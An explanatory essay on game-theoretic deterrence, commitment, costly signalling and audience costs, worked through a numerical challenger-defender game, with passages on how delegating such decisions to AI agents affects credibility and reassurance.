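# Commitment, signalling and deliberate ambiguity when decisions are delegated to AI agents

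## What deterrence and restraint require

Deterrence means keeping another party from acting by making it expect a response that leaves it worse off. States deter invasions with armies, shops deter thieves with guards, and an established firm may deter a newcomer by letting it expect a price war. Restraint means not using an advantage that one has or could gain and, as a strategy, convincing others that one will not use it. Economists and political scientists study both with game theory, the mathematics of situations in which each party's best choice depends on what the others choose. Much of that work dates from the Cold War. It is about what one party must make another believe to stop it from acting, and it assumes that people make the decisions. Governments and companies have since begun to hand parts of such decisions to software, which raises the question of whether it matters if a person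 or a machine decides.

The economist Schelling, in *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, argued that the difficulty of deterrence lies more in intentions than in weapons. Nobody doubted that the United States would defend California, he wrote, but he had heard Frenchmen doubt that it would fight for France. A threat or promise is credible when the other side expects its maker to carry it out. Schelling borrows an example from Joseph Conrad's novel *The Secret Agent*, in which a chemist walks past the London police with explosives in his jacket and a hand on the detonator. He is safe as long as the police believe he would blow himself up, whether or not he really would.

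Resolve is a party's willingness to carry out its threat. Only the party itself knows its resolve, which makes resolve an example of what game theorists call a type, meaning whatever a party privately knows about itself. Game theorists had no good way to analyse games in which players do not know each other's aims until John Harsanyi supplied one in the late 1960s, as Mäler recounted in his *Award ceremony speech* for the 1994 economics prize, which Harsanyi shared.

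### A challenger and a defender

A small game with numbers makes these ideas easier to handle. A defender holds some object, say a piece of territory or a market. A challenger decides whether to attack, and if it attacks, the defender decides whether to fight or yield. Fighting saves the object but costs the defender 30. The object is worth 40 to a resolute defender and 20 to an irresolute one. Measured against a quiet life in which nobody attacks, the outcomes are these:

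| Outcome | Challenger | Resolute defender | Irresolute defender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Challenger stays out | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Challenger attacks, defender yields | +10 | −40 | −20 |
| Challenger attacks, defender fights | −30 | −30 | −30 |

If attacked, a resolute defender fights, because it would lose 30 by fighting and 40 by yielding. An irresolute defender yields and loses 20. The challenger cannot tell which type it faces. It gains 10 if the defender yields and loses 30 if the defender fights, so if it puts the chance of a fight at *p*, attacking is worth 10(1 − *p*) − 30*p*, or 10 − 40*p*. The challenger therefore stays out when *p* is 25% or more.

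Now suppose the challenger thinks that 10% of defenders are resolute. Attacking is then worth 6 on average, so the challenger attacks. One defender in ten fights and loses 30, while the other nine yield and lose 20 each, for an average loss of 21. Even the resolute defenders are attacked and have to fight, because there are too few of them to deter the challenger.

### Why an empty threat fails

An irresolute defender can announce that it will fight, but this won't deter a challenger that knows the defender is irresolute. The announcement doesn't change what the defender loses by yielding or fighting. The game can be solved by backward induction, which means starting at the last move and working back. Once the challenger has attacked, the defender loses 20 by yielding or 30 by fighting, so it yields. The challenger can predict this, so it expects 10 from attacking and 0 from staying out,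 and it attacks.

Nash equilibrium, the older notion of a stable outcome, does not catch this flaw. It requires only that no player can do better by changing its own plan alone, and the plans "stay out" and "fight if attacked" meet that requirement even if the defender is irresolute. Given the defender's plan, the challenger would lose 30 by attacking, and the defender loses nothing by holding a plan it never has to carry out. In 1965 Selten proposed a stricter test, which requires the plans to form a Nash equilibrium in every subgame, meaning whatever remains of the game from any point onward, including points the players never reach. This test rules out threats and promises that a player would have no interest in keeping. Selten later gave it its present name, subgame perfection, in *Reexamination of the Perfectness Concept for Equilibrium Points in Extensive Games*.

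A threat can be credible even if carrying it out would badly hurt the side that made it. When both sides lose 30 in a fight, the resolute defender still fights because its alternative is worse. In his lecture notes *National Security Strategy*, Slantchev (2014) rejects the common claim that a credible threat must hurt the opponent more than the threatener. He applies the same backward reasoning to a stylised version of the Cuban missile crisis. If Soviet ships ran the American blockade, the United States would prefer fighting to a humiliating retreat. The Soviet Union foresees this, so it prefers to keep its ships away.

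Selten himself found a case, which *The Chain-Store Paradox Revisited* (Trockel, 1986) sets out, in which backward induction gives an answer that is hard to believe. A chain has a branch in each of 20 towns and faces one potential competitor per town, one after another. If a competitor stays out, the chain earns 5 and the competitor earns 1. If it enters, each earns 2 if the chain accommodates it and nothing if the chain starts a price war. In the last town there is no later competitor to deter, so the chain would accommodate an entrant, and the competitor enters. Nothing that happens in the nineteenth town can change that, so the same reasoning applies there, and so on back to the first. All 20 competitors enter and the chain earns 40. Yet if the chain had fought the first seven entrants and this had deterred the next nine competitors, it would have earned 45 from those nine towns alone.

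Selten (1974), in *The Chain Store Paradox*, called this a "disturbing disagreement" between plausible behaviour and the theory. In 1982, David Kreps and Robert Wilson, and separately Paul Milgrom and John Roberts, proposed a resolution. They assumed that competitors see a small chance that the chain profits from price wars or always responds to entry with one. An ordinary chain then has reason to fight early, because every price war raises later competitors' estimate of the chance that they face the aggressive kind. Almost all competitors stay out until close to the end, when the chain has too little future business left to protect.

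The challenger in the game above has a 10% doubt of this sort, but the game has only one round and no later challenger to impress, so the doubt alone does not protect the defender. Backward induction also has a mixed record in describing how people behave. Kamiński (2017) notes that experiments, together with puzzles like Selten's, greatly reduced its appeal for some games. It remains the right test of whether a clear-headed opponent would believe a threat, which is different from predicting what a given opponent will do.

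### Stopping an act and demanding one

Deterrent threats are meant to keep the other side from acting. Schelling coined the word compellence for threats meant to make it act, such as by withdrawing from a place it already occupies. A deterrer can lay a minefield and wait indefinitely, and the other side determines when, if ever, the mines go off. A compeller has to set a deadline and start something that will stop only when the other side gives way. "Go back" also leaves open how far, unlike "stop where you are." In a film Schelling cites, a pirate captain puts a knife to a captive's throat to learn where the money is. The captive keeps quiet, and the captain puts the knife away because killing him would not reveal where the money is.

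Deterrence has its own weakness. Slantchev describes how a challenger can use salami tactics, making a series of gains that are each too small to trigger the response. In the example above, a quarter of the object is worth 10 to a resolute defender. If fighting still means a loss of 30, even that defender will give up the quarter when considering it alone.

### The promise inside the threat

The threat "One more step and I shoot" deters only someone who believes he will live if he stands still. Schelling argues that the object of a threat is to give somebody a choice, so each threat needs an assurance, which is a promise of restraint. Pauly (2025), in *The Art of Coercion*, calls this coercive assurance, a pledge not to punish the target once it has met the demand. He distinguishes it from the promise to defend an ally and from the general message "I mean you no harm", which a party can hardly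 send while making a threat.

In the game, deterrence is harder when the challenger has no assurance that it will be spared if it stays out. So far, staying out has been worth 0. If the challenger instead fears that the defender will strike anyway with probability *q*, and it would lose the same 30 from such a strike, staying out is worth −30*q*. The challenger then holds back only if *p*, the chance of a fight, is at least 25% + 0.75*q*. At *q* = 20%, the required chance rises from 25% to 40%. If the challenger is certain of a strike whatever it does, it has no reason to prefer staying out, even if the defender is certain to fight.

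In this game, no defender would punish a party that has complied, since a strike would lower the defender's payoff by 30 and gain it nothing. Slantchev observes that the maker of a threat bears a loss when the threat fails, while the maker of a promise bears one when the promise succeeds. Here the promise of restraint involves no loss, and backward induction supports it. Pauly objects that much of the literature has treated this favourable case as the general one. The party making threats may have other demands outstanding, as when South Africa's government concluded in the 1980s that giving way on nuclear weapons would bring no relief from sanctions over apartheid. Several parties may be able to punish, and satisfying one does not bind the rest. A concession can also reveal past misdeeds and invite new demands. Saddam Hussein told his advisers in the 1990s that Iraq would face sanctions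 with or without inspectors, and he chose to defy.

Measures that make a threat more believable can make the assurance less so, a trade-off that Pauly calls the assurance dilemma. He says it partly explains why powerful states do so poorly at coercion. By the counts he cites, American threats have succeeded between 18% and 31% of the time, but those counts may leave out parties that gave way before anyone made a threat. Pauly's case studies also concern compellence, which he chose because assurance is harder to convey there. In deterrence, the assurance often needs no separate effort because, as Schelling notes, every day that the target stays back and nobody shoots confirms it.

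Restraint can no longer be taken for granted when each side could gain by striking first. In *The Hobbesian Trap*, Baliga and Sjöström (2011) model two leaders who decide simultaneously whether to attack, each knowing only their own cost of attacking. Some figures that fit the model's conditions illustrate how fear spreads. Suppose that attacking a peaceful opponent brings a gain of 1, being attacked while peaceful costs 11, and each leader's cost of attacking is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 10. Leaders with a cost below 1, a tenth of the total, attack whatever they expect the other side to do. The risk of facing one of them makes attacking the better choice for anyone with a cost below 2. Now a fifth of leaders attack, which raises the threshold to 3, and it keeps rising until everybody attacks. Nine in ten leaders would have kept the peace if they had been sure the other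 side would. Because these leaders attack out of fear, they need a believable promise of restraint from the other side, not a threat.

### Handing over part of the decision

In the running game, the defender has to raise the challenger's estimate of the chance of a fight from 10% to 25% without making it fear a strike even if it holds back. Commitment is a step taken now that removes a later option or makes it less attractive, as when an army burns the bridge behind it. A signal is an observable act or statement from which others infer a party's type. Deliberate ambiguity is a party's choice to leave others unsure what it has, what it will do, or what would trigger a response.

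Delegation, which can serve any of these purposes, means handing a decision to another decision-maker, human or machine, before the moment of decision. An AI agent is a program, these days usually built around a language model, that pursues an assigned goal by choosing and carrying out actions. Its operator is the person, company or state that deploys it and gives it instructions. (Economists also use "agent" for anyone who acts on another's behalf, a general or a lawyer for instance.)

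Few operators delegate every decision to an AI agent. *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* (Lonergan, 2025) lists military uses that range from sorting intelligence, through modelling scenarios and recommending a course of action, to leaving the decision to an agent. In arrangements between recommendation and full delegation, the agent proposes an action and waits for a human to approve it, or acts unless a human stops it in time. Under full delegation, it acts with no human review.

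A system's position on this scale determines whose preferences count at the last move. If the software only advises, the operator still chooses between losing 20 and losing 30, and an irresolute operator yields unless the advice sways it. If the software acts without review, the operator's reluctance no longer protects the challenger, who has to predict what the software will do. Even modest partial delegation can be enough to deter the challenger. If the challenger believes that an irresolute defender's system would fight one time in six, the overall chance of a fight reaches 25% and the challenger stays out.

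But the challenger has to believe both the threat and the assurance. Lonergan suggests that autonomy could make threats more credible if a state can show its adversary what the system will do, which is difficult when the software's workings are opaque even to the engineers who built it. She also warns that autonomy may destroy reassurance when nobody can easily call the system back, or when the adversary suspects that nobody can. She offers these as propositions for others to test, but the arithmetic of the running game supports them. Suppose an automated defence raises the expected chance of a fight after an attack from 10% to 40%. The challenger stays out if it trusts the system to leave it alone otherwise, but attacks if it sees more than a 20% risk that the system will strike regardless.

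## Commitment: giving up the option to back down

The irresolute defender in the running game yields to an attack because it loses 20 by yielding and 30 by fighting. Suppose it first makes an enforceable bet with an outsider, under which it owes 15 if it yields. It would then lose 35 by yielding, so it would fight. A challenger that knows about the bet stays out, and the defender never has to pay. The bet is a commitment because it makes a later option, yielding, worse for the defender. Any stake above 10 would work because, without the bet, the defender loses 10 more by fighting than by yielding.

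An analyst's prediction that the defender will probably fight does not change the defender's losses. Neither does the defender's intention to fight, since the defender can drop the plan without penalty once the attack has come. A promise can be a commitment, but Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, defines it as one made to the other party in the bargain, who can release the promiser from it, as a lender can forgive a debt. A threat must not give the other party that power, because a challenger who could cancel the defender's bet would do so and then attack.

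Reputation is what others conclude from a party's past conduct. It becomes a commitment only when the party stakes it on a particular act, and Schelling points out that this requires publicity. A union that deals with many employers can say that a concession to one would weaken it with all the others, but only if the others will hear of the concession. (The watchers may also be voters or allies who punish a leader for backing down, a penalty known as an audience cost.)

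### The power to bind oneself

In Schelling's example of a bet, a buyer would pay up to $20,000 for a house, and the seller knows this. The buyer bets a third party $5,000 that he will pay no more than $16,000. Paying a dollar above that would cost him more than $21,000, so he would rather lose the house. A seller who would rather take $16,000 than keep the house has to accept. The buyer gains this advantage without lying or becoming richer or cleverer. Schelling concludes that a bargainer's hold over an opponent may come from "the power to bind oneself".

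Schelling saw the same logic in less artificial settings. Before wage talks, union leaders stir up their members so much that the leaders could not settle for less than $2 an hour even if they wanted to. American diplomats bargain more firmly when a law fixes their position and everybody knows that Congress will not meet in time to change it. In both cases negotiators gain by having less authority. Schelling recalled in *Bargaining as Binding Oneself* that the idea came to him in graduate school from reading reviews of von Neumann and Morgenstern's *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*, though not the book itself. He then kept seeing it in practice during five years of foreign-aid and military negotiations.

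A party needs to commit itself only if it would rather not carry out its threat. It accepts being bound because, if the threat works, it never has to carry it out. A resolute defender would fight anyway and only has to make that known.

### Chicken with one commitment and with two

In the game of chicken, two drivers head straight for each other and each can swerve or go straight. The first number in each cell is driver A's payoff and the second is driver B's:

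| | B swerves | B goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| A swerves | 0, 0 | −1, +1 |
| A goes straight | +1, −1 | −10, −10 |

If A pulls off his steering wheel and throws it out of the window while B is watching, B can choose only between losing 1 and losing 10, so B swerves and A wins 1. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios* uses this example to explain commitment mechanisms, and argues that AI systems better than humans at binding themselves could keep agreements more reliably but also make threats more effective. In his 1956 essay, Schelling describes a driver who speeds up until he can no longer stop, leaving the other driver with what accident law calls the "last clear chance" to avoid the crash.

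The advantage depends on the other driver learning of the commitment while he can still swerve. Suppose both can throw out their wheels at the same moment, without seeing what the other does. Throwing out the wheel is then the same as choosing to go straight. If B goes straight with probability *p*, A expects −*p* from swerving and (1 − *p*) − 10*p*, or 1 − 11*p*, from going straight. These are equal when *p* is 10%. The game therefore has a symmetric equilibrium in which each driver goes straight 10% of the time, and they crash 1% of the time. Each loses 0.1 on average, slightly worse than if both always swerved. The game also has two asymmetric equilibria, in which one driver always goes straight and the other always swerves, but the payoffs don't determine which driver does which.

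A driver gains by throwing out the wheel if the chance that the other has already done so unseen is below the same 10%. Above that, the risk of a crash outweighs the prize. If both are sure to commit, both lose 10. Schelling describes bargainers who send binding final offers by post, so that each may sign before the other's letter arrives. He adds that a party known to be out of reach has an advantage, because no message can deter it from committing. Being first matters so much that commitment can turn into a race, which is a serious problem for agents that can read each other's code.

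### Committing to a reply

"I will go straight" is an unconditional commitment. In the running game, the equivalent would be a defender bound to fight whatever the challenger does. The challenger would then lose 30 whether it attacked or stayed out, so it would have no reason to stay out. Deterrence needs a conditional commitment, "I will fight if you attack", which binds the defender to a rule for responding to the challenger's move.

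Such a rule has two halves, and sometimes the defender must back both with a stake. So far the defender has had nothing to gain from striking a challenger that stays out. If it could gain 5 by doing so, a bet against yielding would not protect a challenger that stayed out, and the defender would need a second bet that made it lose more than 5 if it struck first. Schelling constructs a game of this kind, in which one player has to commit to answering each of the other's two moves with the opposite of what it would then prefer.

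A conditional commitment also needs a trigger that both sides can recognise. Schelling argues that if the limit is vague and somebody crosses it, both parties will want to agree that nobody did, since neither wants the punishment. In 1950, the American agency running the Marshall Plan, the aid programme for post-war Europe, announced that it would give more money to countries with sound policies and less to the others. But it had not yet decided how much each country would otherwise receive, so nobody could have checked afterwards whether it had rewarded or punished anyone, and the announcement seemed implausible. For similar reasons, Schelling doubts that a union could commit itself to a wage of $2.07½ an hour, though it could commit itself to a principle that happens to yield that figure, such as matching the cost of living.

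A commitment with a precise trigger leaves the other side free to make moves that don't set it off. In June 1945, French troops were occupying a province in northern Italy, and France had announced that it would treat any Allied effort to dislodge them as a hostile act. Schelling thinks the Allies got them out by gradual pressure, much as a landlord shuts off the utilities instead of evicting a tenant by force.

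### When the other side sees imperfectly

The driver who throws out his wheel wins because the other driver sees him do it. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, asked what happens when the second mover sees the first move almost, but not quite, perfectly. His answer was that even slight noise removes the first mover's advantage. His example fits two firms that choose how much to produce. Turocy (2016), in *Finding all equilibria of a two-player game*, gives these payoffs, with the leader's first:

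| | Follower produces little | Follower produces a moderate amount |
|---|---|---|
| Leader produces a lot | 5, 2 | 3, 1 |
| Leader produces a moderate amount | 6, 3 | 4, 4 |

If the firms choose at the same time, the leader does better with a moderate amount whatever the follower does, so both produce a moderate amount and each gets 4. If the leader goes first and the follower sees its choice, the leader produces a lot. The follower then cuts back, because that earns it 2 instead of 1, and the leader gets 5, which is 1 more than it gets without commitment.

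Now suppose the follower receives a report of the leader's choice that is right 99% of the time. If the follower is certain that the leader will produce a lot, it treats a report of "moderate" as an error and produces little anyway. But a leader that knows this gains by producing a moderate amount, which brings it 6 instead of 5, so the follower's certainty was mistaken and this is not an equilibrium. If the follower is instead certain that the leader will produce a moderate amount, it again ignores the report and produces a moderate amount itself, and the leader can do no better than to do the same. This is the only equilibrium in pure strategies, meaning plans without any randomising. It gives the leader 4, as if it had never moved first, and the argument is the same if the report is wrong once in a million times.

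Van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, replied that the conclusion depends on ruling out mixed strategies, in which players randomise. If the report is 99% accurate, the game has another equilibrium in which the leader produces a lot 99% of the time. A report of "moderate" is then as likely to be a true report of the rare choice as a false report of the usual one. The follower therefore has no grounds to dismiss that report and responds to it by producing a moderate amount about half the time, which removes the leader's gain from cheating. The leader gets 4.99 on average, nearly all of the original 5, and still gets about 4.88 if the report is 90% accurate. Turocy calculates that this equilibrium exists as long as the report is right at least 75% of the time.

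The theory therefore allows both outcomes (and a third, in which the leader produces a lot only 1% of the time). Van Damme and Hurkens also offer a theory of how players choose among equilibria, and it selects the one that favours the leader. But in *Does Noise Undermine the First-Mover Advantage?*, Schlag and Oechssler (2001) studied the noisy game under many models of learning and evolution, and almost all of these allowed the outcome in which the leader has no advantage.

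In *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, Huck and Müller (1998) had students in Berlin play a similar game for real money. Leaders wrote their choice on a sticker inside an envelope, then drew one of 100 numbered chips to determine whether the outside of the envelope would show the choice correctly. With 1% noise, 13 of 20 leaders made the committing move in the first round and 19 of 20 in the fifth. With 10% noise, the number rose from 7 of 20 in the first round to 14 in the fifth, and in a separate session of ten rounds it rose from 3 of 11 to 9 of 11. Followers mostly trusted what the envelope showed. Across all rounds with noise, they read 212 times that the leader had committed, and they responded as if the leader had not in only 16 of those cases.

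The experiment is evidence against using Bagwell's result to predict how experienced players behave. But the first round with 10% noise was closer to his prediction, and parties to a serious crisis may not get the further rounds that the students had to learn in.

Noise matters less in chicken. Bagwell's theorem, as Huck and Müller state it, is that the noisy game has the same pure equilibria as the game in which both sides move at once. In chicken, "A goes straight, B swerves" is one of those equilibria. "A swerves, B goes straight" is another, in which B is sure that A will swerve and ignores any report to the contrary. A can therefore still win by making a noisy commitment, but is no longer guaranteed to.

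Deterrence is closer to Bagwell's example, because binding oneself usually costs something. Suppose the challenger knows the defender is irresolute, the defender must pay a fee of 1 to arrange its bet, and the challenger's report on whether the bet exists is 99% accurate. If the challenger were certain of the bet, it would stay out regardless of the report, so the defender would skip the bet and save the fee. In the pure-strategy equilibrium, therefore, the defender makes no bet, the challenger attacks, and the defender loses 20. In the mixed equilibrium, the defender makes the bet 97% of the time, and the challenger attacks about one time in twenty after a report of no bet. The defender then loses about 1 on average.

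A similar problem arises when the follower has to pay to see what the leader has done. A follower who is already sure of the leader's move will not pay to check it, and a leader whom nobody checks has no reason to keep to its commitment. *The Fragility of Commitment* shows that in many standard games even a small cost of looking reduces the leader's payoff to what it would be if nobody could look. It also finds that commitment regains its value if the model allows for players making mistakes, which fits the behaviour of the Berlin students.

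### When the commitment can be undone

A bet with an outsider is a weak commitment because the outsider can agree to cancel it. After an attack, the defender in the running game would lose 30 by fighting, and the outsider would collect nothing. If the defender instead pays the outsider 5 to cancel the bet and then yields, it loses 25 in total. The outsider gains 5, and the challenger gains 10 instead of losing 30. All three prefer this to a fight, so a challenger that foresees the deal attacks despite the bet.

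Schelling noticed this flaw in his own example, since the seller of the house could pay the third party a modest sum to release the buyer. He wrote that such a contract moves the bargaining to another person, in the hope that this person will be harder to reach or less willing to give way. Making many bets with many people helps, because buying them all out takes time and money. So does choosing an outsider whose business depends on never renegotiating. Physical steps such as throwing out the wheel avoid the problem, because nobody is left who could agree to reverse them.

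### The price of lost flexibility

A player who makes an irreversible commitment cannot correct it later. Van Damme and Hurkens (1993), in *Commitment Robust Equilibria and Endogenous Timing*, describe a choice between moving early, which forces the opponent to adapt, and moving late, which lets a player adapt to the opponent. In some games moving early is a mistake. For example, a footballer who committed to shooting a penalty to the left would only help the goalkeeper.

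In the running game, a defender that does not bind itself faces an attack and loses 20. If it binds itself absolutely, it loses 30 whenever the challenger attacks anyway, perhaps from desperation or misjudgement. Binding is still the better choice if the chance of such an attack is below two in three. If circumstances changed so that the defender would lose 200 in a fight, binding would be better only if that chance were below 10%. The original bet, with its stake of 15, is safer because the defender could yield, forfeit the stake and lose only 35. But a challenger that knew of the change would expect the defender to yield and would attack, so the option that limits the defender's loss also weakens its threat.

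Britain faced this problem in 1939. In March it publicly guaranteed Poland's independence, when the Soviet Union might still have joined an alliance against Germany. In August, Germany and the Soviet Union signed a pact that ended that hope and made Poland far harder to help. Germany invaded on 1 September, and Britain declared war two days later but could not save Poland. Schelling calls that declaration a matter of policy, not a reflex, in contrast to the defence of Britain's own shores, which everybody expected. The guarantee had made backing down more damaging but still possible. It did not deter Hitler, but Britain honoured it even though circumstances had become much worse since March.

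A party can keep some flexibility by dividing its threat into smaller ones. Schelling suggests that a donor who threatens to end all aid may not be believed, while one who threatens to cut a little after each misuse of funds probably will be, and a few early cuts make the later ones more believable. Smaller threats also help against salami tactics. A resolute defender will not accept a loss of 30 from a full fight to keep a quarter of the object, because that quarter is worth only 10 to it. But it will accept a loss of 7.5 from a fight a quarter of the size, and it can decide again before the next step.

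## Signals: showing what one would do

The commitments in the previous section change what a defender would do. A defender that is already resolute only needs a way to show that it is.

A defender can't show that it would fight just by saying "I will fight." If the challenger believed those words, an irresolute defender could save 20 by saying them too. Every defender would therefore say them, so the challenger learns nothing and attacks as before. Game theorists use the term cheap talk for statements that have no direct effect on payoffs and bind nobody. They call an outcome pooling if all types act alike, and separating if each type acts differently and so reveals which type it is.

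### When words alone inform

Cheap talk can still carry information when the speaker and the listener want similar things. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in 1982 that the closer their interests are, the more precise the message can be. Suppose an ally needs somewhere between 0 and 100 brigades, with every number equally likely. Its patron wants to send exactly what it needs, but the ally always wants 10 more. The patron can't trust an exact number, because the ally would add 10. But the ally can truthfully say "few" if it needs fewer than 30 and "many" if it needs more. The patron then sends 15 or 65, the average need in each case. An ally that needs exactly 30 would like 40, which is equally far from 15 and 65, so allies on either side of that line have no reason to lie. An ally that always wanted 25 extra would say "many" whatever it needed, and the patron would learn nothing.

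A defender and a challenger have much less in common, but Trager (2010), in *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy*, argues that even adversaries can sometimes inform each other by words alone. In the autumn of 1876, Russia asked Germany what it would do if Russia went to war with Austria-Hungary. Germany replied privately, and as delicately as it could, that it could not guarantee its neutrality. Germany had taken no action and no public had heard the reply, yet from then on Russia expected Germany to support Austria. Trager explains that a state that thinks another is hostile may look for new allies, arm itself or strike first. Germany's reply risked provoking such a response, and a less resolute state would have avoided that risk.

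In the running game, suppose a challenger that believes the message "I will fight" stays out but also makes an alliance that leaves the defender 25 worse off. An irresolute defender would rather yield and lose 20, while a resolute one would rather lose 25 than fight and lose 30, so only the resolute defender sends the message. It is still cheap talk because the loss comes from the challenger's reaction, not from speaking. If the loss were less than 20, both types would send the message, and if it were more than 30, neither would. Trager finds that a resolute state may hide its resolve to catch the other side unprepared, which may lead to a war that a warning would have prevented.

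### Paying now, or paying for backing down

When words are not enough, a party can send a costly signal. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) distinguishes two ways for leaders to do this. They can sink costs that they bear whatever happens next, for example by mobilising troops, or they can tie their hands by making a public threat, which brings an audience cost only if they back down.

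In the running game, a sunk cost between 20 and 30 separates resolute defenders from irresolute ones. A resolute defender will incur it to avoid a fight in which it would lose 30. An irresolute one won't, because it loses only 20 by yielding. The challenger can therefore attack only the defenders who don't incur the cost. At 20, the lowest cost that works, both types lose 20, resolute defenders by signalling and irresolute ones by yielding. The average loss is only 1 less than without a signal, but nobody fights.

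An audience cost of 5 is too small to do this. An irresolute defender may still bluff, because it loses 25 if it threatens and then yields, compared with 30 if it fights. If no irresolute defenders bluffed, the challenger would believe every threat and they would all want to bluff, but if they all bluffed, the challenger would learn nothing from a threat and would attack everyone. In equilibrium, a third of them bluff. Out of 100 defenders, 10 threaten sincerely and 30 bluff, so 25% of threats are sincere, which leaves the challenger indifferent between attacking and staying out. It attacks 80% of those who threaten, so a bluffer loses 20 on average, the same as if it had kept quiet. The average loss is 24 for resolute defenders and 20.4 across all defenders, and 8% of cases end in a fight.

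An audience cost above 10 works like the bet in the previous section, with voters or allies replacing the outsider who collects. Even irresolute defenders would fight if challenged, so every defender makes the threat, the challenger stays out and nobody loses anything.

The large audience cost has a drawback when some challengers will attack whatever they expect the defender to do. If 20% of challengers are like this, it leads to war 20% of the time, because every defender now fights. With a separating sunk cost, war breaks out only when such a challenger meets a resolute defender, which happens 2% of the time. Fearon found the same trade-off in his model, where tying hands does better on average but carries a greater risk of war.

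Many real signals cost the sender money whatever happens and also make it more willing to follow through. Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, points out that a state pays for mobilisation whether or not it fights, but mobilisation also makes victory more likely and so makes fighting more attractive. Bluffing is possible in his model, but not in earlier models with only one of these effects.

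### Four kinds of cost

A party incurs sunk costs immediately, whatever it does later, but incurs audience costs only later and only if it backs down. In *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, Quek (2020) identified the two other combinations. A party incurs installment costs later, whether or not it backs down. It incurs reducible costs immediately, but recovers some of their value if it carries out its threat.

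If the United States builds a nuclear base on an ally's soil, the construction is a sunk cost and the upkeep is an installment cost. Quek estimates the upkeep of one base in Europe at about $260 million a year. President Kennedy's televised speech during the Cuban missile crisis is a standard example of tying hands, because he made his threat in public. In the same speech he announced that the families of American personnel were leaving the base at Guantanamo. That was a reducible cost, because the evacuation would be useful if war came.

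An installment cost works much like a sunk cost as long as the challenger is sure the defender will keep paying. Otherwise an irresolute defender could promise the payments and stop once the danger had passed, so a defender using installments may also need to tie its hands. A reducible cost can make even an irresolute defender willing to fight. Suppose a defender in the running game spends 11 on shelters that would save it 11 in a fight. Its total loss from fighting is still 30, but if it is irresolute, its loss from yielding rises to 31. It would therefore fight, so the challenger stays out. Every defender loses the 11 it spent, which is more than it would lose with a large audience cost but less than with a separating sunk cost.

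Quek tested the four kinds on 1,707 American adults. Each of them read about a country that threatened war over a piece of territory, with a signal that cost it 0, 2 or 10 on a scale where 10 meant extremely costly. They then rated how likely the country was to carry out the threat, from 0 to 6:

| Kind of cost | Cost of 0 | Cost of 2 | Cost of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
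| Tying hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Installment | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

A small cost made the threat more believable only when the cost was reducible. A large cost helped in every row, although for installments the difference from a threat with no cost could easily be due to chance. The rows are hard to compare because the rating of a threat with no cost varied from 3.11 to 4.45 with the wording alone.

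People also give free threats more weight than they should under the theory. In earlier games that Quek ran with real incentives, free threats deterred 51% of players online and 56% of those at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Receivers gave way about as often whether or not the sender had sunk a cost, though the cost was fairly small. Decision-makers may read signals more in line with the theory. In *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes*, Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon ran a survey experiment with members of Israel's parliament and found that both sunk costs and tied hands affected how resolute a country seemed, as they did among the general public.

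### Do audiences punish leaders who back down?

A large audience cost is the best option for the defender in the running game, so it matters whether leaders can create one. The usual test is a survey in which some respondents are told about a leader who stays out of a crisis, and others about a leader who makes a threat and then backs down. Many such surveys have found that people approve less of the leader who backs down.

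It is less clear why audiences punish leaders who back down. If people were worried about their country's reputation, they would object only when their own leader does so. But an experiment described in *Why Audiences (Mostly) Don't Care about Reputation in Foreign Policy* (Duck of Minerva, 2019) found that Americans also disapprove of foreign leaders who back down. *Decomposing Audience Costs* (Kertzer and Brutger, 2016) argues that audiences punish leaders both for inconsistency and for threatening force at all. Only the penalty for inconsistency ties a leader's hands. The penalty for making the threat applies even if the threat succeeds, so it is closer to a sunk cost. The subject of the threat matters too. According to *Trade Rage* (2021), Americans punish a president for threatening to raise tariffs but generally support backing down, apparently because they don't want to pay higher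 prices.

The other side also has to know about the penalty. *Audience costs in the eyes of an adversary* (Takei, Moon and Imada, 2026) surveyed 1,404 Americans about a foreign country in a dispute over a US military base. When the country's leader made a threat and dropped it, the share of respondents who thought the country's own people approved was 28.6 percentage points lower than when the leader made no threat. The drop was about the same for dictatorships and democracies, which is evidence against the popular idea that democracies make more credible threats because voters can remove their leaders. Even in a democracy, citizens can't punish a failure they never hear about, and *Looking for Audience Costs in all the Wrong Places* (Baum and Potter, 2013) argues that electoral institutions affect how easily they find out.

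Historical cases give the theory less support. Marc Trachtenberg studied a dozen crises between great powers and found little evidence that audience costs were crucial in any of them. Takei and colleagues note that Khrushchev does not seem to have seriously considered American domestic politics during the Cuban missile crisis, despite Kennedy's speech. Gartzke and Lupu also have doubts about audience costs, but they find such case studies unconvincing and ask for evidence of the mechanism itself.

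*Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War and Peace* (Crisman‐Cox and Gibilisco, 2018) explains a deeper problem with looking for audience costs in history. Leaders who expect a very large penalty will never back down, so nobody would observe the penalty. The paper instead estimates the costs with a statistical model, and its results imply that larger audience costs would bring more peace worldwide, because they discourage opponents from starting disputes. This does not contradict Fearon's warning. In the running game, a large audience cost leads to fewer fights than no signal if less than 10% of challengers cannot be deterred, and to more fights if the share is higher.

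Reiter (2025), in *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*, argues that states mostly avoid tying their hands because they fear being dragged into the wrong war. He finds that all alliance treaties since 1945 leave their members room to stay out, and that leaders prefer sunk costs. There is good evidence that people disapprove of leaders who back down, but much less evidence that their disapproval is strong enough to make a leader fight. The outcome of the running game depends on whether the penalty exceeds 10, and a fall of 28.6 points in approval can't be converted into the game's units.

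### Deciding in advance how to signal

Sawada, Boleslavsky and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Signals for Deterrence*, look for a better signal than ordinary sunk costs for defenders that can't create large audience costs. In their model, the defender first adopts a rule that assigns a visible act to each level of resolve it might have, and the challenger sees this rule. The defender then learns how much it values the object in dispute and performs the act the rule prescribes. The challenger decides whether to attack, and if it attacks, the defender can still fight or yield.

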